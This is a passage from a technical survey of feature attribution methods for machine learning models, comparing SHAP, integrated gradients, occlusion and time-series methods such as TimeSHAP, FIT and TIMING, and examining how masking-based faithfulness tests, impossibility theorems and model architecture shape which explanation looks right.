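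| Method | Seconds per explanation, real data | Seconds per explanation, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation Explainer | 484 | 1,124 |
| Sampling with grouped inputs | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| SHAPformer | 0.60 | 21.9 |

Much of the speedup comes from grouping, which by itself makes sampling more than 100 times faster. On the synthetic data, grouped sampling, which only approximates the Shapley values, was faster than SHAPformer. SHAPformer's forecast error was about 1 percent higher than a plain Transformer's, and its training took roughly 12 times as long.

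Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's values are true to both the model and the data. The values are exact for SHAPformer, since it makes a real forecast from each subset of inputs. But training with some inputs hidden encourages the model to spread its reliance across correlated inputs, so its explanations don't carry over to a Transformer trained in the usual way. On the real data, SHAPformer ranked past demand first, while the Permutation Explainer applied to the plain Transformer gave more weight to the hour and the day of the week. The comparison changes both the model and the removal rule, so it can't isolate the cause of the difference.

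Transformers also need an explicit signal for order, because attention alone treats its inputs as an unordered set. Many add a position vector to each word's vector, while others rotate the vectors inside the attention layers. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, show that layer-wise relevance propagation loses part of the total relevance if it ignores the share due to position. If a word contributes 3 to a sum and its position contributes 1, their rule gives a quarter of the credit to the position. IG involves a similar choice in its baseline. Setting only the word vectors to zero gives all the credit to the words, while setting the position vectors to zero as well makes each attribution combine the word's identity with its position.

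### What to remove from a sequence

An analyst who perturbs a sequence can remove a single reading, a window of readings, all variables at one moment, or one variable over the whole period. This choice can matter more than the attribution method. If a patient's heart rate stays high for an hour, removing one minute of it loses little information, while removing the whole hour may change the prediction completely.

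With a recurrent network, the analyst also has to decide what happens to the hidden state. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest approach, which freezes the state and perturbs only the current input, so it assigns no attribution to earlier inputs. Treating the state as one extra feature gives all the earlier inputs a single shared attribution. TimeSHAP instead perturbs the sequence itself and runs the network from the beginning, so each perturbation also changes the later states.

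TimeSHAP arranges the input as a grid, with variables as rows and events as columns, and replaces removed entries with the variable's average in the training data. It can remove whole rows, whole columns or single cells, and it estimates Shapley values with KernelSHAP's weights. Row and column attributions divide the same total, since both start from a grid of averages and end at the full sequence.

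Long sequences would need too many coalitions, so TimeSHAP first groups old events. It splits the history into an older and a more recent part, computes the Shapley values of the two parts exactly from four coalitions, and moves the split backward in time until the older part's attribution falls below a threshold. That part then counts as one feature. A similar grouping makes it feasible to compute attributions for single cells, each of which is one variable at one event. Bento and colleagues give an example with 60 events and 10 variables, or 600 cells. If two events and three variables stand out, their six shared cells stay separate and everything else forms seven groups, which reduces the number of coalitions from 2⁶⁰⁰ to 2¹³, or 8,192. Grouping old events can hide influential ones, because a strongly positive event and a strongly negative one can give the older part a total attribution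 near zero.

Bento and colleagues tested the method on a GRU that detects bank account takeovers. For sequences the model flagged, they could group all but the most recent 10 percent of events. The last event accounted for only 41 percent of the score on average, so freezing the hidden state would have missed most of the explanation. The client's age had a surprisingly high attribution, and a later audit found that the model raised more false alarms for older clients.

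FIT uses a different definition of importance. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, ask how well a new reading alone explains the latest change in the model's prediction. They measure change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The score is

KL(new prediction ‖ old prediction) − KL(new prediction ‖ prediction with only this reading added)

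Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.1 to 0.8 after an hour's new measurements. FIT's first term is 1.36. If the new blood pressure alone raises the risk to 0.7, the second term is 0.03 and blood pressure scores 1.34. If the new temperature alone raises it to 0.2, temperature scores 0.53. The two scores sum to more than the total shift of 1.36, so FIT lacks completeness, and they don't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk.

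To compute the prediction with one reading added, FIT keeps that reading and samples the others at that moment from a generative model that has learned how the series usually continues. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* describes the reverse, in which FIT replaces the scored reading and keeps the others. The difference matters when two readings are redundant, because keeping either one can explain the whole shift in the prediction, while replacing either one may change nothing.

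On simulated data in which the outcome switches between two hidden states, FIT identified the important readings with an average precision of 0.171, compared with 0.041 for IG and 0.025 for a version of occlusion. This comparison may favor FIT because the ground-truth labels mark a reading as important only when the hidden state changes, which is what FIT is designed to detect, even though the relevant variable also determines the outcome at other times. On a simpler task with isolated spikes, the same version of occlusion scored 0.932 and FIT 0.866.

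FIT can also miss delayed effects because it measures a reading's effect only on the prediction made when that reading arrives. WinIT extends FIT by adding up a reading's effects on the predictions over a window of later steps.

Dynamask searches for a mask instead of scoring one removal at a time. The mask assigns each reading a number between 0 and 1, which Dynamask adjusts to preserve the prediction while keeping as few readings as possible. Its smoothed replacement values keep the perturbed series plausible, but smoothing hardly changes a long, steady stretch. If a constant high temperature drives the prediction, Dynamask can replace each reading with an almost identical one and mark none of them as important.

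### Changing the path of integrated gradients

With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients scales every value in the series by the same factor, so it never tests what happens when only one segment changes. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) keeps randomly chosen segments at their actual values while scaling the rest up from zero, and averages the results over many random choices.

This makes IG a mixture of gradient and perturbation methods. If only one reading starts from zero, its attribution equals its occlusion score, because nothing else changes along the path. If every reading starts from zero, the method is ordinary IG. If a segment starts from zero, the attributions inside it add up to the effect of occluding the segment. In the saturated model with two events, giving each event a 50% chance of starting from zero produces attributions of about (0.45, 0.05), halfway between occlusion's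 zeros and IG's values. These sum to half the gap, so the method does not satisfy completeness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

One study compared attribution methods on a GRU that predicts deaths in intensive care. It scored each method by removing the method's 50 highest-ranked readings one at a time and adding up the size of every change in the prediction.

| Method | Total change in the prediction |
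|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 |
| Captum's GradientShap | 0.327 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.071 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 |
| WinIT | 0.020 |
| FIT | 0.015 |

Plain IG did far better here than three methods designed for time series, and TIMING improved on it only slightly. On sensor data from boilers, TIMING raised IG's score much more, from 0.752 to 1.578. But Jang and colleagues designed the measure, and it gives a method credit for finding readings that move the prediction in either direction. On an older measure, the share of predictions that stay the same when 20 percent of the readings are removed at once, IG and Dynamask both scored 0.974.

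Other variants change the baseline. A healthy heart never produces a flat line of zeros, so *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) uses the same person's resting heartbeat as the baseline. The method shifts the resting signal by up to one beat to align it with the signal being explained. Without this step, IG would treat a difference in timing as a difference in the heart's activity. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns about a similar problem in simulated weather. A chaotic system may never reach its average state, and the path between two realistic states can still pass through impossible ones.

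Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, change the features and keep completeness. In one of their examples, a network distinguishes slow waves of about 1 cycle per second from faster ones of about 4. IG over time marks peaks and troughs at regular intervals, which reveals little about what the network detects. They convert the series into its frequencies, apply IG to those and convert back before each model run. Nearly all the attribution then goes to the 1-cycle or 4-cycle component, which is easier to interpret. Because this conversion is linear, a straight path between two series is also a straight path between their frequencies, so the model receives exactly the same inputs as under ordinary IG and the path is no more realistic.

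The integration path may be a bigger problem for language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that integrating from a baseline of zeros made a gradient method's attributions worse and slower to compute. Near the start of the path, the input is almost indistinguishable from an empty one. The study combines each word's values by taking the length of their vector, as the recommendation benchmark does, which discards the sign and breaks completeness. A word with values 3 and −4 has a net attribution of −1, but its vector has a length of 5, so this step can account for part of a disagreement between two studies.

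### When one method stands apart

A comparison on brain recordings shows that the division into perturbation-based and gradient-based methods can be a poor predictor of disagreement. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a convolutional network, which has no recurrent state, to detect depression from electroencephalograms (EEG), recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. The data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people, each recorded with 19 electrodes.

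They ranked the electrodes by average absolute attribution and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. IG scored 0.93 with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Permutation, a perturbation method that swaps an electrode's signal between recordings, still scored 0.89 with IG and 0.87 with Grad-CAM. DeepSHAP scored only 0.36 to 0.44 with the others. Of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 electrodes, IG and Grad-CAM ordered about 165 the same way, while DeepSHAP agreed with the other methods on about 116 to 123.

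Šarčević and Frid contrast a Shapley-based method, DeepSHAP, with gradient-based and perturbation-based ones. But they ran DeepSHAP through Captum's version of DeepLIFT, so it belongs with the gradient methods. A difference between the families therefore can't explain why DeepSHAP stands apart from the other methods.

The cause could be DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer rules, but the settings differed too. DeepSHAP compared each recording with 40 random training samples, while IG started from zeros or random noise. DeepSHAP also explained a general sample of test recordings, while IG explained only patients' recordings that the network had classified correctly. The other methods agreed closely when attributions were averaged over time and over many people, but attributions to particular moments were unstable, and Šarčević and Frid found no consistent short-term patterns in them.

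## How to test which explanation is right

An attribution can be right in three senses. It can be an accurate calculation of the quantity its method defines, it can be faithful to what the model uses, and it can identify the features that matter in the world. Suppose a clerical error gave most defaulters in a lender's training data low application numbers, and the model learned to rely on those numbers. An attribution that gives the application number most of the credit could be accurate and faithful, even though the number has no bearing on whether anyone repays.

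Accuracy is the easiest to check, by comparing the attribution with an exact calculation or a run that uses more computation. Testing whether an attribution holds in the real world requires evidence from outside the model. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions describe real-world causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions. Most of the dispute between perturbation and gradient methods is about faithfulness.

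### The main tests and what they assume

A deletion test replaces features one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and records the score after each step. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. Many studies also run the deletion in reverse order and use the average gap between the two curves:

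degradation score = (1/m) Σ (score with least important removed first − score with most important removed first)

where the sum runs over m steps. It is positive for a useful ranking and near zero for a random one. The test assumes that the replacement values carry no information of their own and that the model responds sensibly to the altered inputs.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use a single cut-off, k. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score after removing the top k features, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other features, and should be small. The two can conflict when features are redundant. For example, if a lender flags applicants who have a default or a bankruptcy, an applicant with both stays flagged when either one is removed. The top feature therefore passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test. Both tests depend on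 the choice of k and on the same assumptions as deletion.

Infidelity checks the size of the attributions as well as their order. It measures how well they predict the effect of a random perturbation:

infidelity = E[ ( Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)φᵢ − (f(x) − f(x̃)) )² ]

where x̃ is the perturbed input. Zero is the best possible value. This formula treats φᵢ as a slope. In the lender's linear example, f = 2a + 10b at (3, 0.1), the contribution of missed payments is 6. Removing all three payments would give a predicted drop of 3 × 6 = 18, when the real drop is 6. An analyst has to divide contributions by the feature's change before using the formula.

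Deletion can lower a score just because the altered input differs from the training data. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) addresses this by replacing the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, training a new model, and measuring its accuracy. The test assumes that no remaining column can substitute for a removed one. If a model uses column A but does not use an identical column B, a faithful attribution gives A all the credit. When A is removed, the retrained model can use B and lose no accuracy, so the faithful attribution fails the test.

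With synthetic data, researchers write the rule that produces the outcomes, so they know which features it uses and can compare each explanation with the rule. This comparison tests whether an explanation is right about the model only if the model has learned to use the same features in the same way.

### Each method as a local approximation

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers one account of why tests and methods disagree. It shows that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the explained model's behavior on altered copies of the input. The methods differ in which copies they use (the "neighborhood") and in whether the linear model has to match the explained model's scores or its slopes. The table assumes a baseline of zeros.

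| Method | Altered copies of the input | Quantity matched |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | almost no added noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | added Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | added Gaussian noise | scores |
| Gradient × input | all features scaled by one factor close to 1 | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | all features scaled by one factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | some features set to zero, with different weights | scores |

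DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM don't fit this scheme.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. For any explanation, however well it fits its own neighborhood, there is another neighborhood where its largest error is at least d. The proof finds an input where the explanation's error is at least d and builds a neighborhood that includes it. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best everywhere, but the neighborhood where a method fails may not matter to any user.

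For a linear model, d is zero and the theorem has no consequences. Saliency and IG still disagree on the lender's score, giving (2, 10) and (6, 1) respectively. They differ because IG multiplies the gradient by the input, and no choice of neighborhood removes that difference.

Han and colleagues propose choosing methods that recover the weights of a linear model. This favors saliency, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for binary ones. The rule is reasonable for someone who wants slopes, but it would exclude the methods that give 6 and 1, which are the correct answers for someone who wants contributions.

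### The circularity argument

The objection to masking tests is that they reward methods for sharing the test's own idea of removal. It has five steps.

1. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a model trained on real data, so a test has to use a substitute, usually the change in the score when features change.
2. To change a feature, the test needs a rule for what replaces it, known as a mask.
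3. Attribution methods rest on such rules too, either explicitly, as in occlusion, or implicitly, as in saliency, which considers only tiny changes.
4. A method whose rule matches the test's mask comes close to calculating what the test measures.
5. A high score may therefore show only that the method and the test define removal in the same way.

For example, saliency ranks credit use (b) first for the lender's score, while IG, occlusion and baseline Shapley rank missed payments (a) first. Higher values are better in the first two rows of the table, and lower values are better in the third.

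| Test | Saliency (2, 10) | IG, occlusion, baseline Shapley (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when the top feature becomes zero | 1 | 6 |
| Average change when the top feature gets noise of 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Infidelity, noise of 0.2 in both features | 0 | 3.9 |

Han and colleagues found the same reversal in a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the prediction little if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient × input did best when the features were replaced with zeros, while SmoothGrad and saliency did best when Gaussian noise was added instead. IG again grouped with the perturbation methods, so the split was between methods that measure contribution and methods that measure sensitivity.

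In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) prove the fourth step for a special case. A method is optimal under deletion if, for every set of features, the attributions add up to the exact drop in the prediction when that set is removed. IG and DeepLIFT meet this condition on linear models. The researchers also ran deletion tests on home-equity credit records with 20 features. On a linear model, the gradient scored only slightly better than random numbers, although it perfectly describes how that model responds to small changes.

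The reason is that the deletion test doesn't account for whether replacing a feature raises or lowers its value. Suppose the replacement value comes from the average applicant, who uses half the credit limit. Removing b then raises it from 0.1 to 0.5, and the lender's score rises from 7 to 11. The slope of 10 correctly predicts this rise, but the deletion test counts it as an error because removing a positively rated feature is supposed to lower the score. The directed test instead uses both the sign of the attribution and the direction of the feature's change to predict whether the score will rise or fall, then checks that prediction.

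This reversed the ranking on the linear credit model. The gradient did much better than the other methods, and DeepSHAP was often worse than random. Without its multiplication by the input, IG scored lower on the ordinary test and higher on the directed one, both on this model and on a neural network. The directed test is therefore no more neutral than deletion. Iselborn and colleagues recommend running both, which makes sense because the two tests measure different things.

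Even tests of the same property can conflict. Across 729 settings of LIME on the credit network, the directed test and infidelity had a rank correlation of 0.70. Since high directed scores and low infidelity are both good, settings that did well on one test tended to do poorly on the other. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the conflict to the narrow range of the infidelity values and a few degenerate settings, and count this in favor of their own test. They may be right, but their argument assumes that the directed test is more trustworthy.

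The fourth step is also weaker for models with interactions. For f = max(a, b) + 0.1c at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.1), so a deletion test removes c first and the model's output goes from 1.1 to 1, 1 and 0. Baseline Shapley gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), so the test removes a and b first and the output goes from 1.1 to 1.1, 0.1 and 0. Baseline Shapley wins because its average output is lower, even though occlusion uses the same replacement values as the test. Masking tests can reveal real failures, and a method that does no better than random on its own kind of mask has a serious problem, but a win on a matching mask is much weaker evidence.

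One reply to the argument is to use several masks. A method that scores best under all of them is more convincing, but averaging over masks can hide cases where the ranking of methods reverses, and the average depends on which masks the researcher included. Another reply is to draw replacements from a model of the data, so that the altered inputs stay realistic. This adds the generative model's error and makes the test circular in a different way. With realistic replacements, the remaining features still provide information about the missing one, as they do in conditional Shapley values, so the test favors methods that share credit between correlated features.

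### Changing the mask on time series

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) tested five attribution methods on four datasets and two kinds of convolutional network. The experiments replaced up to half of each series in steps of 2 percent. The table gives degradation scores for one network on Wafer, a set of sensor readings from chip manufacturing.

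| Method | Zeros | Local average | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.079 | 0.054 | −0.098 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.119 |
| GradientShap | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.177 |
| Occlusion | 0.278 | 0.058 | −0.204 |

Occlusion scores far above the other methods with zeros and lowest with noise. Its negative score with noise means that removing the readings it ranked least important did more damage than removing the ones it ranked most important. The network and the attributions are the same in every column.

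Average scores also hide large differences between classes. Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their scores, so when the classes have equally many examples, the adjusted score is the score of the worse class. On FordA, a dataset of engine readings, occlusion scored 0.205 on one network when zeros were the mask, but its adjusted score was −0.001. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other almost zero, so for half of the examples the test could not distinguish the attributions from a random ranking.

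Baer and colleagues suspect that the network associates certain replacement values with one of the classes. If it associates a flat stretch of zeros with class 0, for example, replacing the evidence for class 0 with zeros raises the predicted probability of that class. Their tests with constant values from −2 to 2 fit this explanation, because negative and positive constants affected the classes differently. But they didn't examine the networks' internal representations, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis.

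*A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) compared seven methods under 16 masks by counting how many predictions flipped, and the method with the most flips changed with the mask. On the 3,601 training series in FordA, occlusion had the most flips when the mask set single readings to zero, with 2,029 against 1,743 to 1,746 for the other six methods. When the mask set whole segments to unusually low values, saliency had the most, with 2,088, and occlusion had 1,639. On a dataset of electrical devices, DeepLIFT had the most flips when the mask used zeros, and KernelSHAP had the most when it used the dataset's maximum value.

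The class effect probably explains the near-identical counts. By Baer and colleagues' figures, the smaller class in FordA has about 1,754 training series, close to the 1,743 flips that most methods produced under most single-reading masks. With these masks, the model was probably assigning nearly every series to the same class, whatever the attributions. The test also allowed up to three-quarters of the readings to change before it stopped, and a count of flips doesn't show how early they happened. These results suggest that one mask is not enough, and Schlegel and Keim advise using several.

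Which method scores best can also depend on the metric. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 methods on 100 test series from each of six datasets. The table shows some of the results for the FordA dataset. The first column of numbers is the share of readings that must be restored, in order of importance, for the network to recover 90 percent of its original predictions. Instability is how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly, and roughness is the average jump between neighboring attributions. Lower is better for all three measures.

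| Method | Readings needed | Infidelity | Instability | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 33% | 1.38 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Occlusion | 43% | 1.38 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Dynamask | 50% | 1.38 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 1.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Saliency | 88% | 1.36 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| KernelSHAP | 90% | 1.38 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

Only the first two metrics are relevant to faithfulness. An explanation could be perfectly stable and smooth just by giving every reading the same attribution. The infidelity values are too close together to support a ranking, and each comes from 100 random perturbations, whereas Iselborn and colleagues needed 640 to get reliable values on images.

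Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, needed the fewest readings. But Mercier and colleagues also randomized the trained weights of individual layers, which should completely change a faithful attribution. On another dataset, guided backpropagation's attributions hardly changed when the last layers were randomized, so they can't depend much on what those layers had learned. A method can score well on deletion or insertion and still fail this check.

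KernelSHAP's poor results may come from inaccurate estimates of the Shapley values. FordA has 500 readings per series, and the study used default sampling settings for every method. One would expect an instability of 0.89 from an estimate with too few samples, so it is weak evidence about exact Shapley values.

### Planted features in tables

*AGOP-IxG* tests five methods on synthetic tables with 20 columns and three classes. A rule computes a score for each class from five or six of the columns, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. The paper's own method is gradient × (input − baseline) with a filter that keeps only the directions in which the network's gradients vary strongly across the training data. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the planted attributions.

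| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGOP-IxG* | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP (DeepExplainer) | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

The new method also gave the least credit to the irrelevant columns. On the nonlinear rule, they received 24 percent of the total, compared with 41 percent under SHAP and 62 percent under LIME.

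These figures are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. For the two harder rules, the "true" attribution is gradient × input applied to the rule, so a method that estimates contributions from a baseline would not match it even on a network that had learned the rule perfectly. The data also don't fully determine the planted attributions, because adding the same multiple of a column to all three class scores changes the attributions but leaves every label the same.

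The networks also reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data but only about 85 percent on new data, so they had probably memorized some noise. If a network uses an irrelevant column, a faithful attribution should give that column credit. The study leaves out misclassified rows for this reason, but a network can also rely on noise in rows it classifies correctly. A filter that removes this credit may make the attribution a less accurate description of the network, even if it matches the rule more closely.

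The study used remove-and-retrain on two real tables, removing up to half of the columns. The area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) ranged from 0.394 for IG to 0.401 for AGOP-IxG on census incomes, and from 0.374 for LIME to 0.383 for gradient × input on credit-card defaults. AGOP-IxG, which led the synthetic benchmark, came last on the census data, though by very little. The protocol ranks columns by their average attribution over the whole dataset, so it can't show which method explains single predictions best. The census table also has 104 columns after one-hot encoding, and when one column of a variable is removed, the others can often replace it.

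### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer about a model from an attribution alone. The user wants to know how the score responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value, and has two possibilities in mind, such as rising and falling. The theorem has three conditions:

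- The method satisfies completeness and is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and IG both qualify.
- Feature j can take values beyond the interval on both sides, and the baseline distribution gives some probability to values outside it.
- The set of possible models includes every function that behaves in either of the two ways inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks can represent such functions.

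Then for any rule that the user applies to the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

For a test that decides which of two behaviors a model has, specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behavior, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the second. If the test decides by flipping a coin, specificity and sensitivity add up to exactly 1.

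Two models can have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. For example, with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness makes the attribution f(1) − f(0). One model is f(x) = x. The other rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with slope −1 and passes through 1 at x = 1. Both attributions are 1, but near the input the first model's score is rising and the second's is falling. More generally, whatever the model does near the input, changing it farther away can produce any attribution.

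The theorem applies to both SHAP and IG, so it doesn't favor either family. It also doesn't imply that they must disagree. It concerns methods that satisfy its two requirements, whereas Sarpong and Commey read it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement unavoidable. The counterexamples need models with only a few linear pieces, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as a result about models with many. That paper also proves a separate impossibility result for one group of correlated features.

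The theorem only rules out using the attribution of 1 in the example to infer the slope. The attribution still correctly measures how far the score rose from the baseline. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it can fail to hold for a smaller set of models, such as linear ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can mislead even for simple models. For the functions axⁿ − x with a randomly drawn a, and a suitable baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time.

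They tested whether this matters in practice on five tabular datasets, training ten small networks on each. One task was to say whether raising a feature slightly would raise the score, and the other was to identify features whose small changes mattered. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every case, while gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. This result is expected, since both tasks measure sensitivity to small changes. Testing this way isn't circular if the user wants to know what a small change would do, because the user's task then determines the test.

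Such a user can also run the model at nearby values. If the score can't change too steeply, enough runs will detect any sizable effect. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1 percent change in the output with more than 90 percent probability and no false alarms.

Their claim that the gradient always succeeds for sufficiently small changes also needs a limit on curvature. The functions 0 and Cx² both have a slope of zero at x = 0, but for any fixed distance from that point, Cx² changes a great deal within it if C is large enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) supply the missing condition in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the explained prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model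 could be any differentiable function, but become informative if its slopes and curvature are low. Marginal SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. They therefore suggest providing information about the model's stability with the explanation, so that the recipient knows how far the explanation supports conclusions about other inputs.

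## Whether the model or the method decides the explanation

Two lenders can run the same attribution method on the same applicant and get different explanations because one uses boosted trees and the other a neural network. A model's architecture can change an explanation in three ways.

The most obvious reason explanations differ between models is that different architectures learn different functions. Suppose one lender's score is 0.6a, another's is 0.9b, and both lenders flag anyone who scores above 0.5. Both flag an applicant with a = b = 1, but with a baseline of zeros, the attributions to (a, b) are (0.6, 0) for the first model and (0, 0.9) for the second.

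Two architectures can also give the same scores on all real data but different scores elsewhere. The copied columns from the section on correlated inputs are an example, where IG and baseline Shapley give all the credit to whichever copy the model uses.

Finally, two architectures can be wired differently but compute the same function on every possible input. IG, baseline Shapley and marginal Shapley values are guaranteed to match only in this case. DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP values can differ even then.

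A faithful method has to give different attributions for two models that compute different functions, so a change in attributions between models isn't a fault in the method. When two methods give different attributions for the same model, the difference can only come from the quantity measured, the settings or the accuracy of the calculation.

### The argument for the model

Some researchers argue that changing the model alters explanations more than changing the method does. An attribution depends on both, but Krishna and colleagues kept each model fixed and compared methods, so they measured only the effect of the method. Measuring the effect of the model requires keeping the method fixed and switching between models that perform about equally well. If the attributions change more when the model is switched, the choice of model matters more than the choice of method, and lenders usually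 choose a model on accuracy alone.

The argument holds only if both comparisons use the same cases, output, baseline, value function and measure of how far two explanations differ. The range of models compared must also be similar in breadth to the range of methods. Replacing logistic regression with a deep network is a much bigger change than replacing IG with expected gradients, so a larger effect would not be surprising.

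### Four networks and ten methods

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest comparison on sequences in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They trained an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a Transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the series. They explained each model with ten methods. Six used gradients: saliency, SmoothGrad, IG, DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and GradientShap. The other four were occlusion of whole regions, ablation of single features, permutation (which swaps a feature's values between series) and sampled Shapley values.

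Their 70 synthetic datasets combined ten layouts of the signal with seven kinds of background, such as plain noise, sine waves and series in which each value depends on the last. Each series had 50 features and 50 time steps. In most layouts, the researchers added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The blocks varied in size, and some moved from series to series while others stayed in place. Some covered most features for a few time steps, and others a few features for most of the series. In two layouts, only the block's position distinguished the classes. The researchers also turned handwritten digits into series by treating one axis of the image as time.

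They removed the cells with the highest attributions and refilled them with new values from the process that had generated the background. This kept the altered series close to the training data, which masking tests on real data can rarely do. At each level of removal, they calculated precision, the share of the removed attribution that lay on signal cells, and recall, the share of the signal that the method had found. They reported results for models with more than 95 percent accuracy.

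Architecture had the largest effect on both precision and recall, while the ten methods were hard to tell apart. For the ordinary LSTM, removing the top-ranked cells lowered accuracy no more clearly than removing random cells, whichever method produced the ranking. For the TCN, accuracy fell most steeply on every dataset when cells were removed in the order given by saliency or SmoothGrad.

Most methods found the right time steps but not the right features. If one feature at a time step had a high attribution, almost all the others at that step did too, whatever their values. The input format affected how clear the attributions were. A convolutional network that read the whole series as an image had clear attributions, but a TCN on the same data mostly highlighted time steps. The TCN's attributions also became clear when Ismail and colleagues unrolled each digit into a single feature with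 784 steps, and became hard to read again with two features of 392 steps each. They leave the mechanism as an open question.

This is good evidence that some networks are harder to explain than others, but it doesn't establish that the model changes an explanation more than the method does. Precision and recall measure how well an explanation identifies the cells that carry the signal, not which of those cells it identifies. If 20 cells carry the signal and two methods each select ten of them with no overlap, both methods have the same precision and recall. Ten methods can therefore have similar scores and still give very different explanations.

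Recall also depends on how much of the signal the network uses. If the network needs only a few of many redundant cells, a faithful method should have low recall. The benchmark's recall also weights each cell by its attribution, so it can stay high when a method misses most of the signal. If ten cells carry the signal, and a method gives two of them 1 each and the other eight 0.05 each, it has clearly found only two. Plain recall is 0.2, but weighted recall is 2/2.4, or 0.83. The ranking of architecture above method comes from comparing box plots, without an estimate of how much each factor contributes.

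### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since most methods found the time steps, the researchers proposed scoring time steps before features. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method R:

1. Set every feature at time t to zero, run R again, and add up the absolute changes in all the attributions. The total is the time-relevance score of t.
2. For each time step whose score exceeds a threshold, mask one feature at a time, run R again and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the feature-relevance score.
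3. Multiply the two scores to get the importance of that feature at that time. Features at time steps below the threshold get zero.

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for the TCN on two layouts (higher is better).

| Method | Block in a fixed place | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Saliency with temporal rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

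Rescaling saliency improved results more than switching from saliency to Deep SHAP did. Rescaling didn't help SmoothGrad or GradientShap, probably because both methods add noise.

The procedure combines the two families by masking inputs and recording how the gradients change. A linear model's gradients are constant, so with plain saliency every score would be zero, even for features that determine the output. Rescaled saliency can detect only inputs whose masking changes the model's gradients. Using IG instead avoids this problem, because masking an input removes its contribution.

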